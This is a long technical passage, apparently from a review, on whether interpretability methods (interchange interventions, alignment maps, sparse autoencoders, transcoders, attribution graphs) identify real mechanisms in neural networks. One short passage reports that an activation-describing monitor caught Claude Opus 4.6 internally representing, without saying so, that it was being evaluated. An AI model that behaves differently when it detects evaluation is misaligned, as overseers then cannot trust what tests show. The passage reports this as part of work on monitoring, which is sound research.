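Researchers usually restrict the test to interchange interventions, which give part of a network the value it had on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of these interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under intervention does not by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A constructive abstraction supplies this information by assigning each variable its own block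 of neurons, as the XOR example did with h₁ and h₂.

Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and then assign the algorithm's variables to those coordinates. In distributed alignment search, they train the map to make the network's output match the algorithm's after each interchange. A transcoder plays a similar role for an attribution graph, but it is not an alignment map because it usually has more features than the layer has dimensions, and it leaves an error.

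### Counting the explanations

More than one explanation can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for incompatible explanations in networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. An explanation here consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour by the same method but differ in algorithm or location.

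Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, requiring the gates to agree with the neurons' activations from layer to layer. The circuits had 535.8 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

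A single neuron can have several interpretations. If its activation is 2x₁ + x₂, it takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four binary inputs. A researcher who counts every value above 0 as true gets an OR gate. Counting only values above 1 as true gives a copy of x₁, and counting only 3 as true gives an AND gate.

Research on attribution graphs also starts from a circuit and interprets it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tried the opposite order too, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Under their assumptions, a network of this depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR. They tested two of these on every subset of neurons and found 159 locations with perfect IIA, including at least one for each formula.

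Repeating the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm in one location. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

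These totals count two circuits that differ by one neuron as separate explanations, so a researcher who considers that difference harmless would count fewer. The circuit test is also weak. If two halves of a network each compute XOR and the output averages them, either half passes with the other removed, although the network uses both. But redundant circuits cannot explain the whole result, because two different algorithms also passed the interchange test in the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the alignment map is not unique even for a given network and algorithm.

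Selecting for simplicity or sparsity did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear at scale needs to show why.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

The choice of alignment map can matter more than the choice of network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that meets five assumptions:

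- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The small XOR network violates the assumption that different inputs give different activations, because inputs 01 and 10 give the same hidden values. That is why the test could reject the algorithm based on "x₁ and not x₂". If we add a third hidden neuron with value 0.001 × x₁ and no outgoing connections, all four inputs give different hidden states, and an unrestricted map can make the rejected algorithm pass.

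The map gives each hidden state three new coordinates: one for "x₁ and not x₂", one for "x₂ and not x₁", and a label for the original input. The first two coordinates each have two possible values and the label has four, so there are 16 combinations. Four occur on real inputs, and the map must pair these with the hidden states those inputs produce. The other 12 occur only after an interchange, and the map can pair each of them with any unused hidden state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The algorithm then passes every interchange test, although the network still computes its answer from h₁ and h₂ as before.

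The theorem concerns whether such maps exist, and Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they can be learned through training. They compared maps that leave the neurons unchanged, linear maps restricted to rotations and reflections, and non-linear maps built from small neural networks. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, with the vectors equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the IIA for the expected algorithms fell sharply by the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

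They then tested language models on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task. Non-linear maps gave a perfect IIA for models of every size when the weights were random, even though these random models do not solve the task. The problem therefore extends beyond the networks that the theorem covers.

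Researchers can rule out some false alignments by testing the map on material that differs in kind from its training set, because a map that has memorised its training examples will fail on new material. In one such test, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low when the test prompts used names that were not in the training prompts.

The other remedy is to restrict the map. In the largest model tested, linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only after training, and their IIA rose as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but have no formal justification for restricting the map this way. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity.

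The evidence on linear encoding is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks appear to encode concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. A linear map can also give a wrong result. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm. In one task, a map more flexible than a rotation could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

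Transcoders are much more restricted than the maps in the theorem, because their features read and write along fixed directions. They are trained to reproduce the MLP's output rather than to match a proposed algorithm, so training does not search for a map that makes a favoured explanation pass. However, restricting features to be sparse and linear assumes that the underlying model encodes information this way. Researchers also regain some freedom when they group features into supernodes by hand, because they can choose the groups after seeing which algorithm the groups would support.

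### Disclosure, prediction and control

Researchers disagree on how to respond to these problems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want papers to follow a convention from econometrics. A paper would state whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the dictionary recovers the model's own basis and that features do not break down into simpler ones.

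Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten papers, which they chose to cover four kinds of method. The sample includes the papers by Bricken and colleagues on SAEs and by Dunefsky and colleagues on transcoders. One person coded all ten. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed assumptions partially, and four stated none. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation metric, such as the effect of removing a component, instead of stating the assumptions behind the causal claim.

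Two people then coded a larger set of 30 papers. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a metric for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions, so finding none is little evidence about the full papers. Agreement was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The close reading of ten papers is therefore better evidence that the practice is common among prominent work, though the sample is too small to show how common it is in the field.

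Other researchers accept an explanation if they can use it to predict and control a model's behaviour, even if several incompatible explanations would also let them do so. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this position with a dispute over alignment search. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can change the output through a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that researchers could still use the resulting explanation to predict and manipulate the model, which was its purpose.

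In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change of aims in their team at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda proposed measuring progress with proxy tasks whose results researchers can test on today's models. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed.

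The interpretability team at Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing neural networks into interpretable components to fully understand their mechanisms. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to detect misbehaviour from their text alone.

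Some newer tools explain activations without attempting to describe a mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Although training did not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, they helped reveal cases in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model represented, but did not mention, that it was being evaluated. The researchers corroborated these findings by other methods.

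Such a monitor can be useful if its descriptions are reliably associated with the behaviour of interest. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to help find the causes of unwanted behaviour, including the factors in the context that drove a model's decision. Finding those factors requires answering a counterfactual question about a particular case. Two explanations that predict equally well can imply different answers, so this goal still depends on identification.

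### Four conditions for an attribution graph

For an attribution graph to identify a mechanism in the underlying model, four conditions need to hold:

1. The evidence and stated assumptions fix the features up to order and scale.
2. The replacement responds to interventions as the underlying model does.
3. The graph omits no common cause of the nodes it contains.
4. Effects do not cancel one another or stay hidden below a threshold.

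To claim that the model implements a particular algorithm, researchers also need a mapping from features to the algorithm's variables. The mapping has to pass the test of causal abstraction, and researchers should limit which mappings they allow before they see which algorithms pass.

The condition on features is necessary because different sets of variables can give the same correct responses to interventions, as in the example of the layer that outputs a + b. Joshi and colleagues add that several dictionaries may score about equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. A researcher can look for this problem by training a second dictionary from a different random starting point.

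The condition on interventions, mechanistic faithfulness, is the causal abstraction equation applied to the replacement model and the underlying model. The equation must hold at least approximately for every intervention in the class the claim covers, as well as on the unperturbed prompt.

Since a researcher can record every activation in a network, a common cause is latent only when the graph leaves it out. Error nodes and frozen attention patterns have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what influenced them. If an earlier feature affects two later ones partly through attention patterns or reconstruction errors, the graph will understate its influence as a common cause.

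The condition on cancellation extends causal faithfulness to the translation between two levels of description. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) gives an example in which a variable X₁ affects X₂ and X₃ equally. If a high-level variable is the difference between X₂ and X₃, the two effects cancel and the high-level model shows no connection to X₁. Holding X₂ fixed would reveal the influence through X₃. Thresholds can also hide effects without cancellation, because an attribution graph includes only active features. If an input raises a feature's preactivation from far below its threshold to just below it, the feature stays at zero and has no node, although a little more input would activate it.

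## Whether training fixes the learned features

Accurate reconstruction does not fix a dictionary by itself. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents "blue" with the direction (1, 0) and "square" with (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Either pair rebuilds every activation exactly, with different coefficients:

| Input | Activation | Original coefficients | Rotated coefficients |
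|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Square | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Blue square | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |

Most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, so a real one would need an extra direction to hold the negative value.

Sparsity can decide between the two pairs. If a fraction p of the inputs are blue squares and the rest are only blue or only square, the original pair has 1 + p active features on average and the rotated pair has 2 − p, so the original pair is sparser if p is below 0.5. Many SAEs instead penalise the total size of the coefficients, which averages 1 + p for the original pair and 1.41 for the rotated one. This penalty favours the original pair only if p is below 0.41. If 45 per cent of the inputs are blue squares, counting active features favours the original pair, but penalising total size favours the rotated one. Which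 pair is favoured therefore depends on how often the properties occur together in the training text and on the form of the penalty, and neither shows which directions the later layers use.

A larger dictionary can represent the inputs more sparsely than either pair. With separate directions for blue, square and blue square, each of the three inputs needs only one active feature, even if the network never processes blue squares as a unit.

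### Limits of unlabelled data

A similar problem arises in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent hidden variables, or latents, from observed mixtures of them. If the mixture is linear, a standard calculation determines everything about it except a rotation. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that only the correct rotation makes the recovered variables independent, provided at most one latent is Gaussian (normally distributed). Two Gaussian latents of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data can reveal the original axes.

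If the mixture can be non-linear, independence no longer identifies the components. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes a construction that Darmois published in 1952. It takes two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, and replaces x₂ with its rank among all cases with the same x₁. The ranks are spread evenly whatever the value of x₁, so the new variable is independent of x₁. The same construction works with a function of x₁ and x₂ in place of x₁, so almost any such function can pass for an independent component. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many solutions exist, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from this result.

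Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any two or more independent latents, infinitely many other sets of latents mix them together and still produce the same distribution of data. One way to build such a set is to convert each latent to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot identify which set generated it. The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right answer.

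The latents may become identifiable if researchers also record a variable that changes their distribution, such as a class label or an experimental condition. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions on the mixing process, including sparsity, that make the latents identifiable without such a variable.

SAEs assume that features add linearly and that few are active at once, so the impossibility results for arbitrary mixtures do not apply to them directly. But an SAE usually has more features than the layer has dimensions, so even a researcher who knows the features' directions cannot recover their activations by inverting the mixture.

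### Several codes for one activation

The coefficients that a dictionary assigns to an activation are called its code. For a known dictionary, a classical condition guarantees that a sparse code is unique. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, meaning the absolute value of the dot product of two vectors of length 1. If a code has fewer than

(1 + 1/μ)/2

active features, every other code for the same activation has more.

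To prove this, suppose two different codes with k and k′ active features rebuild the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most k + k′ directions that equals zero. Take the dot product of this sum with the direction that has the largest weight, w. That direction contributes w, and each of the others can cancel at most μw of it. There must be at least 1/μ others, so k + k′ is at least 1 + 1/μ. If k is less than half of this bound, k′ must be more than half.

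With μ = 0.1, the limit is 5.5, so the condition covers codes with up to five active features. Real dictionaries are far from meeting it. One common setup for small language models has 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.033, so the condition covers at most 15 active features at this size. Codes with 40 may still be unique in practice, but showing this requires a different argument.

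In the dictionary with directions for blue, square and blue square, an activation can have more than one code. The largest overlap between two directions is 0.71, so the condition guarantees a unique code only when one feature is active. The activation (2, 1) has two codes with two active features each: 2 of blue plus 1 of square, or 1 of blue plus 1.41 of blue square.

A rule for choosing codes does not ensure that the data determine the dictionary. If blue and square always occurred together in the same proportion, the data would reveal only their sum, and no such rule could separate them. A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. An attribution graph needs a stable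 dictionary and stable codes, because the dictionary determines which nodes are possible and the codes determine which ones appear on a prompt.

### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived the best possible weights for a simplified SAE and found that it generally fails to recover the true features. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. One feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the other. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the shared dimension holds 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature looks weaker than the one with its own dimension, and the feature with strength 0.8 would have no node in an attribution graph because the SAE returns 0 for it.

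This interference requires at least two features to be present together. Cui and colleagues proved that as features become extremely rare, so that almost every input contains at most one, the best SAE recovers them exactly. If the SAE has as many features as the data, this solution is also unique, apart from the order of the features. Features in language are unlikely to be this rare, since a token in context usually has many properties at once.

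*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves another guarantee, for a training method that adjusts each feature's bias to control how often the feature is active. The method recovers all the true features if each activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative coefficients and the data meet further conditions. A practical version also learned more consistent features than standard methods on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof does not cover the usual training methods, and it cannot show that a language model's activations meet its assumptions.

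The encoder is another obstacle. Classical sparse coding searches for the best reconstruction with a limited number of active features. One such search, matching pursuit, picks the feature whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. SAEs and transcoders use a one-step encoder, which scores every feature against the whole activation, so choosing one feature cannot change another's score. Nelson and colleagues argue that this encoder is too simple to find the classical solutions, the only ones the classical guarantees cover.

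They instead guarantee that two SAE training runs will give nearly the same directions and codes if both reconstruct almost every input well, if the features active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular, and if features occur in varied combinations. The allowed difference between runs shrinks to zero only as the reconstruction error does.

Nelson and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic activations generated from 4,096 known directions and on real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained each SAE design with different seeds, which set the random starting weights, and compared the results. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions and the overlap between the sets of active features, where 1 means perfect agreement. Each row adds a change to the one above.

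| SAE design | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active sets | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Allows negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pushes active directions apart | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Uses a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the encoder was clearly a bottleneck. Using matching pursuit to find the codes, while keeping the dictionary that allows negative coefficients, raised the overlap of active sets from 0.487 to 0.914, and the five-step encoder made it almost perfect. On Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable features, so better reconstruction does not guarantee more reproducible features. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to difficulties in training.

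### Changing the seed

The features an SAE learns from a language model depend partly on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same match with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 features each shared 30 per cent.

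The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as seeds were added, and was still about 35 per cent with nine SAEs for Pythia. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Features overlapped more in the older ReLU design, which penalises total activity, than in the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

A clear label does not show that a feature is reproducible. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature's match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and an unrelated explanation. A researcher using only that SAE would never see the country-name feature in a graph.

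Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They found that 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the criterion is looser, requiring only that a feature have a similar decoder vector in the other dictionary. Training on 10 billion tokens still left about 8 per cent of features unstable. A ReLU design almost eliminated unstable features but explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at a similar sparsity.

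The unstable features matter less on average. They are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often respond to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to offset the difference in frequency, and removing the unstable features still had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. But an attribution graph describes a single prompt, and a feature with little average effect could be decisive for that prompt, particularly in a task that depends on spelling, such as forming an acronym.

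Individual unstable features rarely reappear from run to run, but the subspace they span stays similar. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with a toy model of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many combinations of directions can rebuild the same points in a plane, and the seed affects which combination training finds.

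Gerasimov and colleagues note that this mechanism is enough to produce unstable features but may not explain every case in a real model. The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is roughly 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in it narrows down the feature's direction only slightly.

### Changing the size

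Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which has no obvious correct value. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some features improved it, which means the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others made it worse by duplicating information already present, but they could replace existing features. In one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 features of a smaller dictionary.

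Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are not necessarily more basic. Leask and colleagues use the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so only one is active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features, used about four to rebuild each vector, and explained 55 per cent of the variance. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, fame and Germany. They conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

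Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the representation is a sparse sum of "atomic" features, with at most K active at once, and that the data explore every combination of K features richly enough. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly using fewer than K active features, and that a dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least 2K active ones. The assumption about combinations rules out the shortcut with three directions for blue, square and blue square, because a single blue-square feature can't rebuild the resulting activations if the strengths of blue and square vary independently.

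Peng and colleagues also proved that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms still recovers the most common ones if its sparsity is set appropriately. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered if it occurs sufficiently more often than all the omitted atoms combined. This predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow.

They tested the prediction on two embedding models, which convert a text to a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, mostly had no matches, and the share that matched never exceeded 15 per cent.

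These results show that some features persist across large changes in size and data, which would be surprising if dictionaries were arbitrary. They do not show that every feature is atomic, since about 30 per cent of the directions did not persist even in the favourable case. It is also unclear how far results from the output of an embedding model apply to the intermediate layers of a model that generates text.

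### Splitting and absorption in a graph

Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can give two prompts that use the same step different nodes in their graphs, which makes a shared mechanism look like two. If several of the narrower features are active together, they divide the broad feature's influence, and pruning may remove some of them.

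Absorption leaves gaps in a feature that should be general. In the example Paulo and Belrose cite, a dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion", and the L feature fails to activate on "lion". Sparsity encourages this. Suppose the activation on "lion" is p + q, where p is the direction for an initial L and q is the direction for everything else about the word. A dictionary with separate features for p and q needs both to be active to reconstruct the activation, but a "lion" feature that writes p + q can do it alone.

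Absorption changes the apparent cause in a graph. Suppose a later feature responds only to the initial letter, so its encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with p and 0 with q. With separate features, the L node has an edge of weight 1 to the later feature and the "lion" node has an edge of weight 0. With absorption, the L node is missing and the "lion" node has the edge of weight 1. Both graphs account for the whole input to the later feature, but a researcher would infer a general rule about letters from the first and a memorised fact about lions from the second.

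The same doubt applies to the "digital" features in the acronym graph. They might reflect something the model learned about that word, or they might have absorbed a general feature for initial letters. Testing the same nodes on unfamiliar words that start with D would help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries solve the problem. Peng and colleagues predict that general features lost through splitting or absorption should return in dictionaries that are large enough. In one case, recovery of a feature for words starting with "a" fell as the dictionary grew and then rose again. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that it was mainly caused by too strict a limit on active features. Absorption is unlikely to explain most of the differences between seeds. Paulo and Belrose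 found no sign of it in their MLP dictionaries, although the available test may not detect it there.

### Neurons and eigenvalues

One can avoid a learned dictionary by using the model's own neurons. They need no further training, so the choice of seed cannot affect them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used MLP layer outputs, which mix the neurons' contributions. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap with SAEs closed with a better method of scoring each neuron's contribution, which freezes nonlinearities much as attribution graphs do.

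In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave an almost perfect circuit faithfulness score on sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". Setting those neurons to their average values removed most of the model's preference for the correct verb.

Using neurons avoids the reproducibility problem, but many neurons are polysemantic and so hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group's neurons changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a CLT in another model. The match is encouraging, but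 Arora's team knew which categories to look for, and over 90 per cent of the circuit's neurons are not in any group.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a property that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. They treat the model's layers as steps in time and describe each activation by the values of a fixed list of functions. They then fit a matrix that predicts these values at the next layer from those at the current one. Changing coordinates alters the entries of the matrix but not its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. For example, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the first of these matrices into the second:

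| Original | | Rotated | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5. In this setting, the set of eigenvalues is called the Koopman spectrum.

Dhor and Chen proved that the spectrum can be recovered from samples of the model's activations. The error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples should halve it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the worst error across the spectrum shrank at about this rate, with a measured exponent of −0.506 against a predicted −0.5. On GPT-2 small, the exponent was only −0.286. The theorem assumes that the list of functions is closed, meaning that each function's value at the next layer depends linearly on the values of the listed functions at the current layer and on the input from attention. For a given list, the spectrum doesn't depend on the choice of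 coordinates, but a different list may give a different spectrum.

The spectrum is also difficult to interpret. Dhor and Chen tested the associated directions on a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. The directions predicted the effects of removing parts of the model better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. Dhor and Chen describe the spectrum as a fingerprint of the model and "not a legible decomposition". It could help researchers compare models, but it does not provide labelled nodes for a graph.

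### What survives a change of dictionary

Claims about single nodes are the most fragile. As a rough guide, if 42 per cent of features recur with a new seed and each does so independently, all three features on a path will recur only 7 per cent of the time (0.42³ = 0.07). Paths in real graphs should do better, because pruning keeps influential features, which are more likely to be stable. The rate for transcoders could also differ, since all these measurements come from SAEs. A researcher can check a particular node by looking for a match in dictionaries trained with other seeds. Both the encoder and decoder vectors need to match, because edges into a feature depend on its encoder and edges out of it depend on its decoder.

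Groups of features are more robust, because a group's total effect can stay the same when its members change. In the "lion" example, the L and "lion" features together have an edge of 1 to the later feature with or without absorption. Similarly, the parts of a split feature can together have the same effect as the original. Combined features are harder to group, because a blue-square feature belongs equally in a group for colours and a group for shapes.

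The choice of groups also needs to be reproducible. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates it by grouping units according to which input tokens influence them and which outputs they promote, so researchers don't have to sort features by reading their labels. The method recovered interpretable groups for the question about Dallas, but the researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

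Subspaces are the most stable, because a subspace's total contribution to a later feature does not depend on which directions a dictionary uses within it. If the activation is (1, 1), the plane containing blue and square has the same effect on later layers whether the graph shows two nodes or a single node for blue squares. A claim about the whole plane would therefore hold under either dictionary, but a researcher could not use it to determine whether the model responded to the colour, the shape or the combination.

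## When the replacement reaches the same outputs by different steps

Even if training produced the same dictionary every time, its features could compute the MLP's outputs by a different method from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers took on this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes activations the model has already computed. If its features are clear and reconstruct the activations well, the description is valid, though it may be awkward for studying the computation. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so clear features and a small error are not enough to show that it uses the MLP's method.

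### A feature for one data point

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly these pairs of features.

Olah then made some of the training inputs copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer has no special response to p, but the transcoder learned a feature that detects p and writes p:

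p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are constants set in training. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On the input p, the dot product is 3, so the activation is 1 and the feature writes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is the correct output. It rarely interferes with other inputs, because x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has to exceed 2. If each of the three is non-zero a tenth of the time, this happens on about one random input in 48,000.

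The new feature makes the transcoder sparser, since only one feature is active on p instead of the three in the correct mechanism. For this to work, the features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ must stay off on p. The feature for x₁ could become ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), for example, which is 1 when x₁ is 1 and the others are 0, but 0 at p. Olah found that the features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ had rotated so that they no longer responded to p.

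Nudging one input shows the difference. The table gives the outputs at p and after x₁ rises by 0.1.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer, after the nudge | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transcoder, after the nudge | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

x₁ affects only y₁ in the layer, but it affects all three outputs in the transcoder. If a later feature reads y₂, an attribution graph for p would therefore show that feature depending on x₁ and x₃. The reconstruction at p is perfect, so the graph has no error node to alert the researcher.

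Such features need both repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two determines whether they form. Repeating p on 5 per cent of inputs was enough to produce one. A language model may itself memorise passages that recur in its training text, in which case a feature for such a passage would be correct, so finding the feature in a dictionary does not show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did. Olah presents the experiment as preliminary.

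### Matching Jacobians

A layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, records the effect of every small nudge at once. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two Jacobians are:

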